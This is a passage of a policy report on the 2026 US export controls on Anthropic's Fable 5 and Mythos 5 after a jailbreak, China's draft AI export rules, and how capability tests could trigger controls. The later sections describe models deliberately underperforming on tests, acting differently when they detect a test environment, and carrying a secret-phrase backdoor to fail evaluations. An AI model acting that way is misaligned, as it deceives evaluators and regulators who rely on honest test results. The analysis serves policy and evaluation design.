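Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because defenders need AI models to help them find flaws in exactly this way. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* also argues that the shutdown harmed security by taking useful tools away from people who protect software, many of whom are not US citizens.

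More than 100 security specialists, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the controls. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, they wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their assessment supported Anthropic's case against the controls but contradicted its claim that Mythos 5 was better than any other model.

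The same argument can support wider controls. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that if the administration thought such restrictions necessary, it ought to apply them to many other companies' models. An official told Axios that the government did not consider other models a national security threat because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. The administration did not say how it measured models against that bar.

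Some people outside government defended the administration, but they talked more about Anthropic's conduct than about the jailbreak. A technology policy expert told Fox Business that a company that leads the debate on AI safety and then seems reluctant to deal with a safety concern should expect a tough response.

### Why were officials already worried about Mythos?

The same official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first, so that it could make sure the government's systems were ready. An official quoted in another Axios report, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), expected this work to take a few weeks. On this view, the main danger was the underlying model's ability, and the jailbreak mattered because it cast doubt on the model's safeguards.

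Intelligence agencies had direct evidence of that ability. On June 11, the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, Democratic senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. A US official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account, saying that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours during a joint exercise with intelligence agencies. The official said this did not mean that Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

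Officials also worried about who was using Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access, and the administration approved it. The company later said it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, summarising the *Washington Post*, write that one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly ended a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

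Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House first threatened export controls over foreign access to Mythos a couple of weeks before June 12. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. A person familiar with the decision told Albergotti that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the controls (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Anthropic says officials did not raise this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

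Some critics suspected a political motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the export controls.

These earlier worries help explain why Anthropic's comparison with weaker models did not persuade officials. The comparison showed that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers little help, but it could not address concerns about Mythos's performance in the NSA exercise or about the Korean company. Those concerns applied mainly to Mythos, and officials could have dealt with them by limiting which organisations used it, so they do not by themselves explain why the government also blocked Fable 5.

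### Why did the letter reach foreign nationals inside the United States?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS can send one without publishing a rule or asking for comments, and the requirement starts immediately. The bureau has often used such letters to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to HSF Kramer, Nvidia received some as recently as 2025. Kessler said the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter to Anthropic.

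Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers that the letter cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

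Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter covered sending the models out of the country and releasing them to a foreign national. The provision on releases to foreign nationals relied on the deemed export rule, so the letter also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

The rule also created problems for Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many companies build AI models into their internal software. If an American company's software passed a foreign employee's question to Fable 5, the company might have made an illegal export without anyone choosing to use the model. The company would have had to check its employees' nationalities and find every program that could call Fable 5.

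### Is using a model an export?

The biggest legal question was whether letting someone use a model "releases" it. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the source code or weights. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export if the companies did not transfer the technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

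The Commerce Department could reply that access gives away some of the technology because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument, because the deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with enough effort.

A second question was whether the models counted as controlled "technology". The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter named no such item. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers could qualify if they helped someone make a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, because users receive the answers. But the letter restricted the models themselves and mentioned no particular answers.

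The letter was also broader than the military-intelligence rule it relied on. The rule applies to certain countries, but Lutnick required a licence for foreign nationals from every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for turning that worry into a worldwide licence requirement.

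The lawyer Brian Egan wrote Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He correctly identified the 2018 act as the likely authority. He expected the department to rely on its power to stop exports that might help build weapons of mass destruction, though the letter cited military intelligence. This difference does not affect his main conclusion that the type of letter was familiar but its breadth was unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

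Egan also saw a sharp break with the administration's earlier policy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department had promised to rescind a Biden-era rule on AI exports because it would burden companies. Egan thought the department should explain publicly what the threat was, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other companies' models might face the same restrictions. But he warned that if the government would not consider broader safety rules for AI, one-off private orders might be its only remaining option.

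Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

### How did the controls end?

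Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Commerce Department teams led the technical discussions. The NSA, the Treasury, the National Cyber Director and the White House science office also took part.

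The Commerce Department first eased the controls on June 26, for Mythos 5 only. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could now give the model, without a licence, to organisations listed in an annex. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic.

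Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, came back first because officials could control its risk by choosing who used it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so they had to rely on its safeguards.

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable 5, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so defenders lost some of the help that Moussouris thought they needed.

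On June 30 Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the two models no longer needed a licence for exports or deemed exports. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other American and foreign partners.

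Anthropic announced four commitments when the controls ended:

- **Early access:** it will let government partners test models that significantly advance national security capabilities, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. Its own staff will work with the testers.
- **Information about jailbreaks:** it will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse, tell the government and share new safeguards for testing.
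- **Joint research:** it will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- **A common standard:** it will work with the government and other companies on voluntary security and evaluation standards, including a proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

Anthropic presents these as its own commitments, not as conditions of a licence. Lutnick's June 26 letter mentions a vaguer promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. The first commitment largely continues existing practice, since Anthropic had already given officials early access to Fable 5. The formal promise to share information about jailbreaks is more relevant to the events of June, when the government heard about the problem from Amazon.

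### What part did CAISI play?

CAISI may have tested Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic said on June 12 only that "the US government" took part in attacking the safeguards. On June 30, it listed CAISI among the offices it had worked with over the previous ten weeks, but did not describe any CAISI test of Fable 5 before the launch. CAISI is the most likely tester because it leads the government's unclassified evaluations, although the NSA could also have done the work.

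It is even less clear whether anyone consulted CAISI on June 12. The detailed accounts by Axios and by Herrera and Nolan describe calls involving Treasury, Commerce and White House officials but do not mention CAISI. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. This could mean that CAISI had assessed the models before Lutnick sent his letter, but Kessler did not say so directly.

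If CAISI did examine Amazon's jailbreak first, it had little time. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and the government demanded the shutdown at 1 p.m. on Friday. CAISI could have repeated a few of Amazon's tests by then. A proper comparison with other models, the most relevant evidence on whether the jailbreak gave attackers any uplift, would have been harder to finish.

CAISI's later role is better documented. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The public knows this verdict only through Anthropic. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he gave no test results.

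Without a report from CAISI, outsiders can't tell how many attacks it tried, how it compared the two sets of safeguards, or whether it agreed that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results. CAISI may not have been free to publish one, since the White House had reportedly told it that month to stop publishing.

Anthropic's wording suggests that CAISI approved of the old safeguards as well as the new ones. This is compatible with Amazon's finding, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. But it is hard to reconcile with the officials' claim that the jailbreak had given access to the model's full cyber abilities.

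### No published standard

A private company's safeguard test set off the controls. BIS lifted them for Fable 5 partly because the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique and CAISI viewed the safeguards as a whole favourably. For Mythos 5, officials relied more on a list of approved users. No published standard specified how serious a jailbreak had to be for BIS to require a licence, or how well a company had to fix it before BIS would lift the requirement.

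It is also hard to infer an unwritten standard from the two decisions. If any successful jailbreak justified controls, they should have stayed in place, because Anthropic still expected people to find more. If only a jailbreak with significant uplift justified them, Anthropic's comparison suggests that the government should not have imposed them. The decisions make more sense as a judgement about how Anthropic responded to the test result. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

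The June 2 executive order did not fill the gap, because it set up a voluntary process that the agencies had not yet designed. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government used export control law "with no published criteria" and with less process than the voluntary scheme. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish criteria by identifying the technical features that cause concern and listing them under 0Y521, a temporary export category for new technologies. Other developers would then know in advance which models might need a licence.

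Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised the episode as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Kessler saw the uncertainty as useful. He told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. He expected the government to write more rules for releasing frontier models, but said that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

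Government intervention has since become less visible. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that by December 2026 the administration had already "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares the NSA's reviews of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime and says it is not entirely clear why the administration keeps the reviews hidden.

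## Should controls on models be triggered by computing power or by test results?

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without publishing any criteria. A government could instead publish a threshold for controls, based on either the computing power used to train a model or the model's test results. Computing power is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it only roughly predicts what the finished model can do. Tests measure ability more directly, but the results come later and can be wrong.

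The United States adopted a computing limit in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later. In October 2026 China proposed using both size limits and performance tests. An American model becomes a covered frontier model based on its test score alone, but the score is secret and the designation leads only to voluntary early access.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS made exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies.

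A common formula gives the approximate number of operations:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

Training on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations for a model that uses 1 trillion parameters for each token. The developer chooses both numbers, so it knows in advance whether the model will exceed the computing threshold.

According to a summary of Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), the control also applied to weights trained on American chips wherever the developer was based. For example, a company in Dubai that had trained a closed model on Nvidia chips could have needed American permission to send the weights to Beijing.

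BIS exempted open-weight models because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat, Caixin Global explains. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there is little point in blocking exports of a model weaker than one anyone can download. The open-weight exemption left a large gap, because a developer that needed a licence to sell its weights to one foreign customer could publish them worldwide without one.

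On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. BIS objected to the burden on companies and to the way the rule sorted countries into tiers. The rescission is not evidence that limits based on computing power fail, because neither objection was about measuring computing power and BIS dropped the rule before anyone could see how its limit would work.

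### China's Announcement No. 48

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies that they planned to add to the country's export control catalogue. The Commerce Ministry classed 23 of them as AI technologies and invited comments until November 15 (商务部, 2026). The ministries would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26.

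The announcement leaves the technical thresholds to an annex. Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities are among the ten best in the world.

The first limit is the same number BIS chose. The second catches some models that the first would miss, because many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the computing limit, but the model would still reach the parameter limit.

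The third condition covers strong models that are below both size limits. Rong's example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ranks in the top ten but has 1.6 trillion parameters, too few for the second condition. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters.

The draft would also control exports based on training data. The ministries would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive category, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", regardless of the models' size or ability.

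For AI agents, the draft relies much more on test scores. According to Rong, it would restrict planning technology that can split a job into at least 20 subtasks, divide up the work with at least 80% accuracy and succeed on at least 90% of the subtasks. It would also restrict tool-use technology if an agent could work with at least 200 software tools, pick the right one at least 90% of the time and succeed at least 90% of the time when combining three or more.

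These scores can be hard to interpret. An agent that succeeds at each of 20 subtasks 90% of the time would finish the whole job only about 12% of the time, if the failures are independent. Another agent might do worse on the subtasks but finish more jobs because it notices and corrects its mistakes. The draft's limit could restrict the first agent but not the second.

### What would China's draft control?

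The Chinese draft applies to technology that leaves the country. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, according to CCTV News' transcript of the Commerce Ministry's answers (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). A company would need a licence to install the model on a customer's servers abroad. It could get a licence automatically if it used its own cloud service abroad.

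Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic went much further because it covered access to the models. Restricting access makes sense if the aim is to stop foreigners from misusing a model, since a hacker can ask for help through an app without having the weights. The Chinese approach does more to keep valuable technology under Chinese ownership.

The blocked sale of Manus, an AI agent company, supports this reading. Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it, but the Chinese government blocked the deal in April 2026. Rong thinks the case did much to push officials towards formal rules on AI exports.

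The Commerce Ministry also cited security, telling reporters that AI technology for generating malicious code can help people attack critical infrastructure and could endanger national security if non-state groups or malicious organisations obtained it. The draft would ban exports of that technology and restrict AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws.

Open-weight models would largely be exempt from the restrictions, as they were under the American rule. Caixin (财新网) reports in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) that the draft excludes models that are already open and offers automatic licences for future open releases. Exceeding the parameter limit therefore has little practical effect on Kimi K3. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a full licence to transfer it abroad.

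### The registration duty already in force

The draft catalogue has no effect on licences until the ministries adopt it. But on October 16 they also required companies to register exports of the listed technologies until the final catalogue takes effect. The draft thresholds therefore already help determine which exports companies must register.

The Commerce Ministry requires registration when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The duty also covers exports that were under way on October 16. The company must report the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal.

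DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered within a week. They then released models openly and licensed them for use abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as an approval, but the announcement calls only for registration. Foreigners had already been using DeepSeek's models for years.

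Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's "objective" technical limits with an American approach that treats countries differently. This is only partly right, because the Diffusion Rule sorted countries into groups but used the same computing limit to decide which models to control.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A model's protections can also determine how dangerous it is to export, and neither its size nor its ranking measures those. After the June controls, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

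- **Capability gain:** how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would score low on capability gain, since Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the results. It also appears to score low on breadth, because it produced a list of software flaws and one demonstration of an attack. There is little public evidence on the other two criteria.

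Anthropic has not explained how to combine the four scores. Suppose each criterion gets 0 to 3 points. A well-known trick that works on the first try for many tasks, but gives attackers nothing new, scores 0 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other criteria, for a total of 9. A secret and difficult technique that lets experts carry out one devastating new kind of attack might score 3 for capability gain and 1 on each of the others, for a total of 6. If officials added up the points, they would treat the harmless trick as worse. A better rule would require a minimum capability gain first and use the other criteria to decide how quickly to act.

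For any finding, whether or not it involves a jailbreak, officials can ask how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. Suppose a new model completes 30 of 100 simulated attacks. If a model that anyone can download completes 28, attackers gain almost nothing that the test can detect, but if it completes only 5, they gain a lot. Officials should also compare the time and skill required, because a model that lets a beginner do an expert's work can be dangerous even if experts' success rate stays the same.

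This comparison would lead officials to relax controls as open models improve. Kimi K3, for instance, raised the level of hacking help that anyone could download. A closed model that gave attackers a significant advantage in June might give them a much smaller one by August. That is a good reason to lift an export control that no longer achieves much, but it does not mean the world is safer.

### Precision, delay, evasion and legal certainty

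| Basis for control | Precision | When the result is known | Easiest way to evade it | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Low, because data and methods also matter | Before training | Train just below the limit | High |
| Parameters | Low, for the same reason | Before training | Train a smaller model for longer | High |
| World ranking | Fair for general ability, poor for danger | After comparison with rivals | Stay out of public rankings | Low |
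| Test score | High for the skills tested | After training | Make the model do worse on the test | High if the test is public, low if it is secret |
| Jailbreak severity | High for one known jailbreak | After someone finds it, often after release | Hide the finding | Low, because someone could find another jailbreak at any time |

Limits on computing power become less precise as training methods improve. If developers halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2027, and the developer could export the new model freely. BIS could lower the limit, but it would cover more large models that are not dangerous. Distillation creates a similar problem, because a developer can copy some of a stronger model's skills with much less computing power than training the original took.

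A control based on rankings adjusts automatically as better models appear, but it can change a model's legal status overnight. If the control covers the ten best models and a rival releases a better one, the tenth-best model drops to eleventh and may no longer need a licence, though it is just as dangerous as before. A workable rule would have to specify which ranking counts, on what date, and what happens to exports that companies have already agreed to.

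The Chinese ministries rely largely on companies to apply these limits by judging for themselves whether a technology is covered. Yuyuan Tantian argues that clear numbers spare companies from guessing. That is true of training operations and parameters, which a developer can look up in its own records, but much less true of a world ranking. According to the same commentary, companies now mainly want clearer instructions on how to comply, and officials adjusted some of the AI thresholds within a few months as the industry changed. Those adjustments suggest that the final numbers will need frequent revision.

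Anthropic had even less guidance in June 2026. Mayer Brown wrote that the controls created uncertainty for cloud-computing companies as well as AI developers. A published test with a clear passing score would have prevented much of that uncertainty. But a public test is easier to prepare for, and once a licence depends on the result, a developer may have a reason to prepare its model to do badly.

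### How could a test miss a model's abilities?

Developers usually want high test scores because good results help sell a model. If a high score means that a company needs an export licence, the company may prefer a low score. A rule based on tests therefore can't rely on the scores that developers choose to publish.

Even an honest test can miss some of a model's abilities, a problem known as under-elicitation. The testers might use a poor prompt, give the model the wrong tools or stop it too soon. GLM-5.2, for example, did worse at mathematics without its developer's special prompt. If a hacking test had a similar problem, a dangerous model could score just below the limit that triggers controls.

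The number of attempts can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack each time it tries. A tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure. An attacker who can run it 50 times has about a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

A rule based on test results should specify how many attempts, what tools, and how much time and how many tokens the model gets. Testers could also train a copy of the model to stop refusing and give it a few worked solutions. If the copy then suddenly does much better, the original probably had the skill already. These steps make the result harder to dismiss as the product of a careless test, though testers may still miss something.

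Yuyuan Tantian makes a good case that many institutions could carry out such checks. Training a top model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one does not require retraining it, and outsiders can inspect and modify their own copy of an open-weight model. To do the same with a closed model, they need the developer's cooperation. The cost of testing rises quickly if testers try many prompts, tools and attempts, so a cheap test is more likely to miss something.

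A model can also behave differently during a test. Simulated networks often contain signs that they aren't real, such as made-up company names or a hidden file that the model has to find. A model could respond to those signs by refusing a task or doing it badly, even if it would complete the same task for a customer. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail hacking tests unless the prompt contained a secret phrase.

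Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work and compare the results with records of how customers use the model. They can also take a digital fingerprint of the model's weights to check that the company exports the version they tested. This would reveal a swapped model, but not a skill hidden in the version that passed.

### What do 41 failures prove?

Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose, on any of the 41 software flaws in ExploitBench. This does not prove that it can't, because a model with a small chance of success on each flaw can fail on all 41 through bad luck.

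Suppose the tasks are independent and the model's true success rate on tasks like these is p. Its chance of failing all 41 is (1 − p)^41. The highest success rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^41 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 0.07

Even with no successes, the true success rate could therefore be as high as about 7%. The testers would need 299 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 1%.

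The real uncertainty is larger, because all 41 flaws are in the same piece of browser software. The model's failures might all come from lacking one piece of knowledge that a better prompt could supply, in which case the formula would make the result look more conclusive than it is. The formula also does not measure the model's ability to attack other kinds of software. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not solve either problem.

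### How could a rule state its margin of error?

A rule could set a limit of 20% on a hacking test and apply it to a range of plausible success rates instead of a single score. It might read:

- An exporter needs a licence if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 20%.
- It does not need one if the whole interval is below 20%.
- If the interval includes 20%, the testers must run at least 200 more tasks within 30 days, and the company may not export the model until they finish.

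Suppose a model succeeds on 12 of 41 tasks, or 29%. This score is well above the limit, but the result is inconclusive because the 95% interval, from about 18% to 45%, includes the limit. The testers run 200 more tasks, bringing the total to 70 successes in 241 attempts. The score is still 29%, but the interval is now 24% to 35%, which is entirely above the limit, so the company needs a licence.

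The rule also needs a method for counting repeated tests. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A company that could demand ten separate tests and keep the best result would have about a 40% chance of getting a dangerous model cleared. Testers can avoid this by combining all the results, as in the example above.

Officials still have to decide what to do if the extra tasks are inconclusive. If a mistake could lead to a catastrophic attack, they might require a licence unless the testers can show that the model's success rate is below a much lower limit, such as 5%. No model could pass that test with only 41 tasks, because a model that failed all of them could still have a true success rate of 7%. The testers would need at least 59 tasks. If a mistake would mainly cost companies sales, officials could allow exports until the testers show that the model is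 above the limit.

A margin of error accounts only for chance, not for under-elicitation or deliberate underperformance, which both make a model look weaker than it is. Officials could allow for these by setting the limit below the level that worries them, but this would restrict more harmless models.

### Using computing power to decide what to test

A government could use computing power to decide which models to test, then use the results to decide which ones need an export licence. A developer planning to use more than 10^26 operations would notify the government before training, so the testers would have months to prepare. Exceeding the computing limit would lead only to a test, so a developer could still export a large but harmless model without a licence.

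A computing threshold could miss small models with unexpected abilities, including distilled ones. The government could also require a test if a smaller model reaches a set score on a public benchmark, or if an outside researcher shows that it gives attackers a significant new advantage. Developers would have less certainty than if computing power were the only trigger, but they would know which evidence could lead to a test.

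Such a rule would have to specify how it treats open-weight models. Both the Diffusion Rule and the Chinese draft treat them leniently, although no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Testing would be most useful before the developer publishes the weights. An American rule could require American developers to test their models by then, but it would have little influence over a Chinese company that trained its model on Chinese chips.

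## What can tests add to intelligence assessments and defence planning?

A test score shows what a model did in a test. An intelligence analyst wants to know whether someone will use the model to cause harm, and a defence planner wants to know what to protect first. Both have to combine the score with information about attackers and targets, much of which is secret.

### From a score to a threat judgement

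To turn a benchmark score into a threat judgement, an analyst has to answer five questions:

| Question | What tests contribute | What else the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Capability evaluations | Records of real attacks |
| Who can get it to do this? | Safeguard tests | Release terms, account records, intelligence about theft |
| How much uplift does it give them? | Studies of people working with and without the model | Knowledge of attackers' existing skills and tools |
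| Do they intend harm? | Nothing | Intelligence about their plans |
| How well defended is the target? | Exercises on the target's own network | Inspections and repair records |

Even the first answer can be unreliable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent ways of making AI tests valid and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge". CAISI has also been cautious about the later questions. After its 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models, it wrote that their security flaws and censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. CAISI had measured the flaws, but the size of the risk also depended on who would exploit them and where.

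A simple formula shows how the answers combine:

extra successful attacks = number of attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

Suppose 20 criminal groups each try to break into a hospital. If 10% would succeed with their existing tools and 30% with the model, the model adds about four successful attacks. If the hospitals fix their known flaws and the rates fall to 2% and 6%, the model adds fewer than one, even though its benchmark score is the same.

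Uncertainty about the number of attackers can also outweigh any improvement in testing. If analysts know only that between 5 and 80 groups will try, the original success rates imply between 1 and 16 extra attacks. Better intelligence about the groups would narrow that range, while a more exact test would barely change it. The formula also leaves out people who would attack only because the model made it easy, and they matter most for open-weight models.

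For intelligence assessments and defence planning, what a model can do to a particular target matters more than how far it lags behind its rivals. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, argues for assessing Chinese systems in absolute terms for this reason. A model eight months behind the frontier can still break into a badly defended network. CNAS also wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. CAISI and UK AISI took a week to publish preliminary results for Kimi K3, and CAISI took about a month for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Three days would be enough for some benchmarks but not for a study of uplift, so an assessment published that quickly would mostly describe what the model can do.

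### How can testers measure uplift?

The most direct way to measure a model's uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. One group can use the model and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. The uplift is the difference between their success rates. NIST's draft guide to evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, is still open for comment.

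Such trials need many people. If 15 of 50 volunteers succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 27. The model might be useless or seriously dangerous. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 5 to 15 points. Benchmarks are much cheaper to repeat, which is one reason agencies have many more benchmark scores than uplift results.

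Researchers also need intelligence about likely attackers to choose the right volunteers. A model might help students a great deal and professional hackers hardly at all. A trial with students would then exaggerate the threat from a foreign military unit, while a trial with professionals could miss the threat from a small criminal gang. For biological and chemical weapons, researchers have to use harmless substitutes for the real task, and someone has to judge how closely the substitutes resemble it.

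### What is the NSA known to do with models?

The best-documented defence use of a frontier model is a kind of test. DiMolfetta cites an August 2026 *New York Times* report, based on accounts from current and former officials, that the NSA was experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos. The agency was testing the defences of American military networks and measuring how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

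Analysts can learn from this work both what the model can do and how well a real target is defended, while a benchmark of browser flaws shows only what the model can do. When the target is an American network, defenders can also add every flaw the model finds directly to a list of repairs. The joint exercise in which Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive American systems was useful in the same way.

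In summer 2026, much of the NSA's role in the testing programme was still only planned. When its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, asked for access to all models, he did not say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased one. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running it on government computers, or receiving it to test the security of classified networks. Only some of these arrangements would let the agency study the model closely. By December, VandeHei was reporting that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slowed them down.

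The NSA can also assess models whose developers stay out of the voluntary programme. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that companies cannot opt out of the agency's classified benchmarking and may never learn their results. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The arrangement helps defence planners, who need to know about dangerous models whether or not the developers cooperate. But without a developer's cooperation, the NSA may have to wait for the public release and test that version.

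Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how well any of this works. They cannot check whether the NSA slowed a model because of its score, because of intelligence about a possible attacker, or for some other reason. CAISI's published results also do not show whether an analyst used them to revise a judgement about China in a classified intelligence assessment.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

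One capability finding visibly affected defence priorities. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

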